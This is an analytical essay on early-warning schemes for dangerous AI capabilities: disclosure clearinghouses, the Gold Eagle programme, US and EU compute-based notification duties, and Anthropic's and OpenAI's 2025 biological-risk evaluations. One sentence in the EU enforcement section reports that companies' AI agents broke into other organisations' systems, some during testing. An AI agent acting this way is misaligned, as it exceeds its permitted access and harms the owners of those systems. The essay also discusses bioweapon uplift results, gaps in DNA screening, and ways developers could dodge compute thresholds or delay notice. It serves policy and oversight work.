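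A year is optimistic. Suppose the company reports three months before release, and a downloadable rival follows four to seven months after release, in line with recent measurements. Defenders then have seven to ten months. That still covers the 180 days of checking and preparation assumed in the earlier example, but it leaves little extra time for infrastructure owners who are slow to install repairs.

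In the other case, a new version of a tool for designing biological molecules produces many more workable designs for viruses, including some whose genetic sequences look unlike those of any known pathogen. DNA suppliers mostly screen orders against a list of dangerous sequences, so they could sell the parts of such a virus without noticing. Academic researchers discover the problem while testing the tool before release and tell the developer, which may be legally required to report it. If the developer doesn't report it, the researchers can tell the coordinator themselves through a whistleblowing channel. Forecasts suggest that many more people could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months.

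A working group confirms the finding in a military laboratory and studies which pathogens the tool could produce. It may ask the developer to verify users' identities and admit only those with an institutional affiliation and a legitimate purpose. Agencies and DNA suppliers develop screening based on a sequence's function rather than its resemblance to other sequences. Suppliers might also require a signed digital certificate showing what the customer asked the tool to design. Other members of the group use the tool to speed up work on vaccines.

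The restrictions on users could be in place within weeks, but new screening methods and vaccines could easily take longer than the 6 to 12 months available. If the tool is open-source, as the paper's summary describes it, the restrictions won't work unless the developer withholds the new version.

The biological case is less reassuring than the cyber one. Cyber defenders can use the dangerous model to find and fix the flaws that attackers would have used it to exploit. Better DNA screening makes a biological attack harder to prepare, but it doesn't make people less vulnerable to the virus.

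### How far the software analogy holds

A software flaw normally has an owner who can fix it, and the danger ends once users have updated. A dangerous AI capability has no equivalent fix. A developer can restrict its own model but not a competitor's, and other models will soon be able to do the same thing. Protection may depend on hospitals, power companies and DNA suppliers, many of which have never dealt with an AI developer.

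Software disclosure is sometimes nearly as messy. A flaw in a widely used piece of open-source code can affect thousands of products, and coordinators exist partly to handle such cases. O’Brien and colleagues say their scheme is only loosely based on software disclosure, and they adapt the practice sensibly. Reports would go to one central office, but agencies that know each field would organise the defence. The government could also order tests of other models of similar size to find out whether the capability was already more widespread.

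People who find software flaws can also put pressure on the software's maker in a way that people who find dangerous AI capabilities cannot. If the maker ignores a report, the finder can threaten to publish it, and the maker knows that customers would then demand a fix. Publishing a dangerous capability would alert attackers while most potential victims had no fix to install, so a legal deadline would have to replace the threat. The paper recommends deadlines without choosing one. It mentions existing American rules that give infrastructure operators 72 hours, and federal agencies one hour, to report certain cyber incidents. Such rules speed up reporting, but they do not make organizations at risk, such as hospitals, prepare.

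The analogy is therefore strongest for cyber capabilities, because defenders who learn that a model can find unknown flaws can use it to list particular flaws, each with an owner. DNA screening is the closest equivalent to a patch in biology, since one improvement by suppliers protects everyone against some attackers. It is hard to think of a comparable defense against a model that is unusually good at manipulating people.

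### Silence and over-reporting

A company that finds a dangerous capability may avoid telling the government because officials might leak its trade secrets or the news might damage its reputation. The finding can also create legal risks. If a model works out classified facts about nuclear weapons, the person who prompted it may have broken the laws that protect those secrets. A chemist who makes an illegal drug to check that a model's recipe works has committed a crime. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) adds that sharing weapons-related findings can violate export controls, so a company is safer staying silent. In 2024, many employees and outside testers had also signed non-disclosure agreements, and no law protected them as whistleblowers.

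The usual remedy is a legal safe harbour. O'Brien and colleagues recommend modelling it on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields organisations that share cyber threat information in the way the law prescribes. They would also exempt trade secrets in the reports from freedom of information requests and protect whistleblowers from retaliation. If Congress did not act, an agency could agree by contract to limit how the government used companies' reports. For sharing between competitors, they cite a 2014 statement by the US antitrust authorities that exchanging cyber threat information would not normally break competition law. They concede that information about capabilities may be more commercially sensitive than information about threats.

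A safe harbour should protect the report but not the later release of the model. Otherwise a company could report a dangerous capability, release the model without adequate safeguards, and claim protection because it had told the government. The safe harbour should not cover false reports either. The proposal includes sanctions for inaccurate reporting and failing to report.

Sanctions, by contrast, encourage over-reporting. If the definition of "dangerous" is vague and a company could be punished for leaving something out, it will report anything that might qualify. O'Brien and colleagues cite the CyberTipline, the American hotline for reports of child sexual abuse material, which has struggled to manage the reports it receives. US law requires online platforms to report such material when they find it, so a platform that is unsure has a strong incentive to send a report and let someone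 else decide whether the material qualifies.

The comparison is a useful warning about incentives, but it exaggerates the likely number of reports. The hotline receives millions a year, while the proposed office would hear mainly from five to ten developers. A large influx is more likely to come from members of the public who think they have made a chatbot do something alarming. But a capability report takes much longer to assess than a hotline report, so even a few hundred poor ones could cause staff to overlook an important one.

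Standard forms and agreed thresholds would reduce the number of pointless reports. The coordinator could also give electronic signatures to developers, known experts and established testers, and read their reports first. This would save time, but it favours the companies that the scheme is supposed to check. An unknown employee's report that a company has hidden a result might be read last. O'Brien and colleagues propose a separate whistleblowing unit staffed by AI specialists, which would solve this problem if it had its own staff and queue.

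### The cybersecurity clearinghouse of 2026

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the creation of an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in Executive Order 14409. The government launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It resembles the 2024 proposal in name and structure but collects different information.

| | 2024 proposal | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a report | A dangerous capability of an AI model | A flaw in software, often found with AI |
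| Participation | Compulsory for a few developers, voluntary for others | Voluntary |
| Home | Undecided; Commerce Department bureau preferred in the shorter version | Treasury, with CISA and the Pentagon |
| Money | About $8 million a year | Existing budgets |
| Fields | Cyber, chemical, biological, nuclear, manipulation, autonomy | Cyber |

The Treasury is a surprising choice because it had only a supporting role in the 2024 plan, in the working groups on cyberattacks and autonomous models. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) explains that large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities. It also quotes Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, who says the Treasury is neither responsible for coordinating repairs nor trusted by the people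 who find flaws. CISA has more of that responsibility and trust, and says it helps to run Gold Eagle, but its position in the government's AI work looks weak. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that CISA was missing from public discussions of a new White House group on AI and cybersecurity.

Reports reach Gold Eagle through VINCE, a system run by the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses the CERT Coordination Center. Software and analysts remove duplicates, check whether the flaws are real and decide which need attention first. The clearinghouse is also meant to stop participants from searching the same code twice and to tell infrastructure operators about repairs. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it mainly coordinates and does not direct companies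 to fix anything.

There is little public evidence of results. At the launch, the White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no figures. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive found that the programme's value was still unclear. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the programme had helped. Moussouris also thought the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts for the work, so reports might wait weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

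The experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed were most hopeful about the last step, telling operators which repairs matter and what to do if they cannot install them. Unlike a volunteer who maintains open-source code, the government knows which industries foreign spies and criminals are targeting. Speed matters because attacks on new flaws came an average of seven days before the repairs, the security company Mandiant reported in March 2026.

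A central store of unrepaired flaws is also an attractive target. A thief who broke into VINCE could obtain information that would otherwise require break-ins at many software companies. Capability reports would be less immediately useful, because knowing that a model can find flaws does not reveal where they are, but a thief could still learn from them which models to steal.

Some critics think the government should not run a clearinghouse. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that finders and software makers already cooperate well under shared norms, and warns that a state-run scheme invites regulatory capture. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI security company Corridor, also sees no need for a new government body, though he would rebuild CISA. This objection is strong for software flaws, since most finders will keep reporting directly to the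 maker, but much weaker for capabilities. A developer that discovers a biological capability has no single maker to tell, and no established way to reach every DNA supplier and hospital that may need to prepare.

Gold Eagle does not meet that need, even for cyber capabilities. Officials might infer that a new model was unusually powerful if its developer suddenly reported hundreds of serious flaws, but the developer does not have to say which model found them or what else it can do. The executive order deals with new models separately, through a voluntary government review before release.

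### Why biology has no equivalent

Cybersecurity had most of the parts needed for a clearinghouse before AI made them urgent. Researchers had reported flaws for decades, software makers had staff to receive the reports, and CERT and CISA knew both groups. Cyberattacks are common enough for defenders to learn from them. Biological attacks are rare, notes Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction. Companies therefore have few real cases to compare with a worrying test result.

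Governments know more than AI developers about who is trying to acquire biological weapons, but they keep most of that information secret. A developer may know that its model can help with a difficult laboratory step, and an intelligence agency may know that a hostile group is stuck on that step, without either knowing what the other knows. Hersman proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center" where government and company staff with security clearances would combine this information, starting with biology. The centre would also test models using classified information and receive companies' reports of suspicious users.

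Unlike in the 2024 scheme, information would flow in both directions, which would give companies a reason to take part beyond avoiding a penalty. Hersman would bar officials from using shared information to punish companies, and would provide safe harbours from liability and export controls. Some of these protections may need new legislation. The centre would also grow slowly, because security clearances take time and go only to US citizens, while frontier developers employ many foreigners.

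The centre would still have to warn people without clearances, and the tearline version of a secret report, which leaves out the classified details, would reveal more in biology than in software. A DNA supplier told to block a sequence learns what an attacker would want to order, and so does anyone who steals the list. Screening by function, as in O'Brien and colleagues' biological scenario, would reduce this problem because suppliers could look for dangerous effects without holding the sequence of each new virus.

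## Notification duties triggered by computing power in the United States and the European Union

A clearinghouse is of little use unless developers send it reports. In 2024 the United States already required reports from some AI developers, and the European Union adopted a similar duty that June. Both decided which developers to cover mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

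### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A developer knows roughly how much computing power a model's training will take before the training begins. Recital 112 of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives this as the reason a developer can notify early, because training takes considerable planning and the computing power has to be allocated in advance. A regulator can hear about a model weeks or months before anyone runs a capability evaluation on it. Compute is also a number, so it is easier to agree on than whether a model is dangerous.

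A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

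For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is 20 per cent above the EU threshold of 10^25 and about an eighth of the US threshold of 10^26. Tripling both the parameters and the tokens would put the model just over the US threshold.

For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 50 billion at a time, training it on the same 10 trillion tokens takes only 3 × 10^24 operations, so the larger model falls below both thresholds.

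### The American duty, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are large general-purpose models that can perform, or could easily be modified to perform, tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The definition sensibly included models with safeguards, because users sometimes get around safeguards and thieves can remove them.

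Each company had to describe its current and planned training, state who owned and held the model's weights, and explain how it protected the training and the weights. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to misuse a model or make it fail. Until the government's standards agency issued guidance on such tests, the report had to include any results on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

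The threshold of 10^26 operations was provisional, and the department could change it. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster with exactly that maximum, running at 40 per cent of it, would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Officials with a list of such clusters would have known roughly who could train a reportable model within a month, and could have questioned an owner that reported no training.

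The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. In September, BIS proposed a permanent system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register.

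Under the proposed rule, companies would email BIS every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct in the next six months. BIS would then send questions on the subjects listed in the order. Companies would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

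In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the proposed rule as a way to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier. Its quarterly schedule was much better suited to reporting training plans than capabilities. Suppose a company reports on 15 July that it will train a model in October. It answers questions about its plans and security in August, and answers the next round by 14 November, while it is still testing the model. It finishes the tests on 20 November and releases the model on 10 December. The next quarterly notice is due on 15 January, and the answers containing the test results are due by 14 February, 66 days after release. BIS could have obtained the results before release by asking a follow-up question, but only if an official thought to ask at the right time.

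### What the government learned, and the objections

There is no public account of the companies' answers to the survey. The Defense Production Act forbids the government from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The proposed rule's one estimate is that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The model threshold, according to the rule, was above all or virtually all models then in use. Officials may have learned a good deal about security and planned training, but there is no public evidence that any report led to a warning or a new safeguard.

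The American duty is a poor test of whether early awareness works, because the survey covered a period when hardly any model was large enough to trigger it, and the permanent system never started.

Critics objected to the legal basis. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, draws attention to the order's reliance on "a Cold War–era law". The law is meant to ensure that industry can supply the country's defence, and a company could reasonably question its relevance to a chatbot. BIS replied that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and security software already use AI, so the government needs to know whether the best models are available, reliable and secure. That is a reasonable argument for asking about cybersecurity, but the case for asking about biological weapons is less direct. There, BIS had to say that the results would show whether the defence industry needed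 investment to counter the danger. Still, a court might well have upheld the rule, because the statute gives the government broad power to demand information and BIS was only collecting information.

The time needed to comply was a weaker objection. BIS estimated 5,000 hours of work a year across all the companies. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. Security was a better reason for concern. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, which suggests that it had not decided how to do so when it proposed the rule.

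The duty's weakest part was its political basis. Pistillo and Stix noted in late 2024 that Donald Trump had promised to repeal the order. He did so on his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the proposed rule. The Congressional Research Service explains that the 2026 order that revived federal interest in frontier models relies on voluntary review, although several states have since passed disclosure laws triggered by compute.

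### The European notice

The EU put its duty in a statute, which is much harder to repeal. Article 51 of the AI Act creates a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. A model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this test is relative, a model could qualify without being able to help with a weapon. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies.

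The official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page gives companies at most two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". This period can therefore start before training does. If a company approves a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations on 1 March, it knows that day that the model will cross the threshold, so the notice is due by 15 March even if training begins in April. If it plans a run of 9 × 10^24 operations and decides on 10 May to extend it past the threshold, the notice is due by 24 May.

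The notice period can start as soon as a company knows its model will cross 10^25 operations. This matters because a cluster at the American reporting threshold could train the example model, with 200 billion parameters, in about three and a half days. If the period started only when the model crossed 10^25 operations, the company could finish training, run its first tests and begin using the model internally before the notice was due.

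But the notice only has to contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which for most developers will be an estimate of compute. The Commission learns that a large model is coming and who is building it, though not what the model can do. It can then schedule discussions and prepare tests, but it cannot yet tell a hospital or a software company what to prepare for, and Article 52 does not require it to warn anyone.

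A developer can contest the classification by arguing in its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer has to prove this, and the Commission rejects arguments that it finds insufficiently substantiated. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. The exception should become easier to use as the frontier advances, because a model just above 10^25 operations will look less like the most advanced ones.

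The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The model's developer can ask for a reassessment six months after such a designation, but only if it gives new reasons.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, leaves a gap in coverage because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 112 clearly indicates that companies should give notice during training, so a company that intends to sell its model has a weak argument for waiting. But a company with no plan to sell the model it trains has a much better argument for not notifying anyone.

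### The model report

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies details that the article leaves out. The European Commission says the Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of developers with the most advanced models.

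Companies that sign this chapter promise to write a safety framework and a separate report on each model. The model report describes the model's architecture, training and abilities, and how the company expects people to use it. It justifies the decision to release the model and must state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It also covers the risks considered, the evaluation results with sample inputs and outputs, the safeguards, and any reports by outside evaluators. The samples are particularly useful for early awareness because a specialist can use them to judge whether the testers really tried to bring out a dangerous ability.

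A company must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. The company may take up to 15 more business days if the office believes it is acting in good faith and it sends an interim report that includes its reasons for going ahead. The office can therefore receive the most informative European document as late as release day, or the full version about three weeks after that.

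In the earlier example, notice on release day gave defenders 30 days less than they needed. The model report therefore comes too late to give defenders a head start, though it is useful for checking a company's decision and for writing better rules. The AI Office could ask for test results earlier, during its discussions with a developer, and a cooperative developer might provide them. The Code largely resolves Pistillo and Stix's complaint that reporting duties were vague, but only partly resolves their complaint that reports came too late.

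Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the Code by August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act. In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission expects such a company to report how it intends to comply, so refusing to sign mainly means losing a ready-made way to show compliance.

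### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers of new models with systemic risk have had to notify the AI Office since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the office could not punish those that did not. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

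In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough. According to the same page, most of the relevant developers have signed the Code.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how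 they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send a second, and can fine the company if it still does not answer.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The requests followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, some of them during testing. Lawyers argue that the Act's exclusion for research puts such testing outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, companies may have to notify the office before training begins, but the office has very little authority over what happens between the notice and the release.

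None of the subjects Virkkunen described was a failure to notify. The number of notifications is not public. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Yet the Commission's guidance for developers, its page on the new powers and its July 2026 announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), do not give the number of notifications or mention a list. The announcement does say that a different code, on labelling AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories.

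Publishing the list would take little effort, and it would let outsiders see whether a model they know to be large is missing. For now, anyone who suspects that a company failed to give notice has to rely on the AI Office or an insider. The Commission has opened a secure channel for employees to report violations, which could help because a company's engineers know how much computing power a training run used.

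### How well compute identifies dangerous models

Compute predicts ability fairly well when developers use similar methods, but poorly when the methods change. Pilz and colleagues described a trend in which each level of performance requires less compute over time, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models as capable as those it once covered. If better methods halve the necessary compute every year, and the example model needs 1.2 × 10^25 operations this year, an equally capable model will need 6 × 10^24 next year, which is below the European threshold.

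A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^25 operations, and many of them will train models well behind the best, so the Commission will receive more notices about models that matter less. It might still miss a small model trained specifically on virology, and the EU has no equivalent of the lower American threshold for biological models.

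Developers now also use a lot of compute after the initial training, for example on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Whether a rule covers this compute depends on its wording. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, the total includes all computing meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The American executive order counted the total used to train a model. The proposed rule was less clear, because it covered any "training run" above 10^26 operations and defined a run as any process by which a model learns from data. A company that used 6 × 10^25 operations on initial training and the same amount on reinforcement learning could have argued that it had conducted two runs, each below the threshold.

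The compute that a model uses to answer questions is a harder problem. A model that works longer on a question, tries several approaches and checks the results can solve problems that it can't solve when it answers at once. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the example model would use 4 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens about one difficult problem, or about a thirty-millionth of its training compute. Adding this to the total would not change the model's classification, although the extra work might enable it to write a working cyberattack.

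| Case | Training compute | Above the EU line? |
|---|---|---|
| Example model | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Equally able model a year later, with methods twice as efficient | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Initial training of 7 × 10^24, then reinforcement learning of 5 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes, because the Act counts both |
| Model trained with 6 × 10^24 that works 100 times longer on each question | 6 × 10^24 | No |

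Defenders of the trigger can fairly reply that it only has to determine which developers must test their models and report the results, not measure danger, and that a mistaken notice places little burden on a company. On this view the threshold should be low, with an easy exemption for harmless models, and the EU's rule is roughly of this kind. The American threshold was ten times higher, which spared companies some paperwork but would have missed the example model. Both thresholds were also open to revision. The Commerce Department had to update its criteria regularly, and the Commission can amend the European threshold. The Commission's research arm published six studies in October 2025 on the threshold, safety benchmarks and other ways to classify models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

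The other main reply is that the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. According to its questions and answers on general-purpose models, it may consider test results, the number of users, how well the model scales, and the tools it can use. Designation works well for an efficient small model or one that becomes dangerous when connected to the right software. But the evidence usually comes late, because a model has no users before release and outsiders can seldom test it before then. Designation can correct the classification of a model already on the market, but it rarely provides the early notice that made compute attractive as a trigger.

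Article 52 does allow earlier notice of such models. Compute only creates a presumption, and the duty to notify applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, however the developer learns of them. If tests during training show that a model using 6 × 10^24 operations will match the best models available, the two-week notification period should start then. The AI Office can check a compute estimate against the size of the cluster and the length of the training run, but it would find it hard to prove what a developer knew about a model's capabilities. A developer that wants to avoid notifying can postpone the tests or interpret the results cautiously.

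## How Anthropic and OpenAI judged their biological-risk thresholds in 2025

A regulator may find it hard to prove what a developer knew about its model, and sometimes the developer is unsure what the model can do. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with a biological weapon. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web, run programs and work through long tasks. Each company had set a threshold in advance, run a range of tests and brought in outside specialists, but neither could tell whether its model had crossed the threshold.

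### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A typical person with such a background would have an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic compared the model's help with what people could do with the tools available in 2023.

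OpenAI's "High" threshold is very similar. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a model reaches it by offering "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" that would enable them to create a biological or chemical threat.

Neither definition specifies how much help is "significant" or "meaningful". If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance is ten times higher, but the novice will still almost certainly fail. Two careful people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether this model has crossed the threshold.

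Crossing the threshold did not prevent either company from releasing a model. Anthropic had to make the model much harder to misuse and protect its weights against theft by most attackers. OpenAI promised not to release a High model until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks. Fortune (2025) reported that, until April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium risk".

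### Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25 per cent on average, the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 42 per cent.

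Anthropic measures a model's "uplift" by dividing the score with the model by the score without it. For Opus 4 this was 63 ÷ 25, or about 2.5. The company had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was therefore just inside the acceptable range, but the groups were too small for that margin to be reliable. If the control group had scored 20 per cent instead of 25, the uplift would have been 3.15. Anthropic sensibly treated the result as too close to rule the capability out. However, every participant made critical errors, so even the better plans would probably have failed.

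No model could have reached the upper limit of 5 in this trial, however dangerous it was. The control score was 25 per cent, so even a perfect score would give an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a raw uplift of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, because the largest possible gain was 75. The trial could therefore suggest that a model was below the threshold but not show that one was above it.

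The other tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Level set in advance | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the capability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Experts' level on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
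| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |

On the first virology task, Opus 4 exceeded the score that was supposed to show a model had the capability. On the questions about biological weapons, it did slightly worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 18, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. The questions with images no longer distinguished between models, because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

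Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's own rule called for further evaluation. The company still judged it to be below the threshold, because it had done clearly worse than Opus 4 in the planning trial and with the specialists. That conclusion is defensible, but an outsider who had only the table of scores could reasonably have applied ASL-3 to Sonnet 4 too.

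### OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI warned that it expected its coming models to reach its High threshold in biology. It had been testing them during training to gauge their capabilities early. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its safeguards would need "near perfection".

ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway, because earlier models had been close to the threshold and this one was slightly better. It thought that several recent improvements that each looked minor could together carry a model over the threshold. That is a good reason to compare a new model with more than just the one before it.

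Several tests compared the model with human experts. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs (42 per cent). On questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, it beat a strong individual expert (63 per cent) but not the experts' consensus (80 per cent). On 350 virology problems, it did no better than earlier models, and all the models, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40 per cent.

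Outside specialists found a clearer improvement. Eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tried the agent on ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10, but warned that its mistakes could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months.

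OpenAI also ran a trial with people who had no background in biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes about making a biological agent, using a search engine for one and both a search engine and ChatGPT agent for the other.

| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) |

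The trial showed no large benefit, but OpenAI had designed it to detect only a large one, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It also used an early version of the product with safeguards in place, so a low score could mean that the model was unable to answer or that it refused. Anthropic had removed the safeguards and allowed two days instead of an hour. The two thresholds are almost the same, but these trials do not show which company's model was more dangerous.

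### Ruling a capability in or out

Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, which are meant to show that a model lacks a capability. As with precursor skills, failure at a necessary task is much stronger evidence than success. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has the capability, so the task has to resemble the real activity closely enough for success to be convincing. In biology this usually means a trial with people, which is slow and expensive.

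A model that passes the rule-out tests may still be harmless, so the developer has to decide what to do without knowing whether it is dangerous. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, a developer that cannot rule out a capability must apply the safeguards that the capability would require, or halt development and deployment until it can. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to apply safeguards.

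Under METR's template, developers also publish two levels for each capability. If a model scores below the lower one, the early-warning level, the developer is confident that it has not reached the threshold. The upper one is the developer's best estimate of how a model at the threshold would score. Anthropic's 50 and 80 per cent levels on the virology tasks work in much the same way.

The early-warning level has to be below the threshold because tests can underestimate a model and a model can improve after a test. METR's template therefore requires new tests at least every six months, and whenever effective training compute, a measure that includes improvements in methods, has grown fourfold. Safeguards also take time to build. Anthropic was already developing its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it released a model that might need them. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it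 decided to apply them to its next frontier model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It is harder to say how far below the threshold the warning level should be. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up, but the company admitted in 2024 that its methods could not predict that far ahead with confidence.

A hypothetical example shows why a positive result on a rule-out test settles so little. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its model has a dangerous capability. Its test catches 90 per cent of the models that have the capability, and wrongly flags 40 per cent of those that don't. Among 1,000 such models, the results would be:

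| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Lacks the capability | 280 | 420 | 700 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

Pr(capability given a positive result) = 270 ÷ 550 ≈ 49 per cent

Pr(capability given a negative result) = 30 ÷ 450 ≈ 7 per cent

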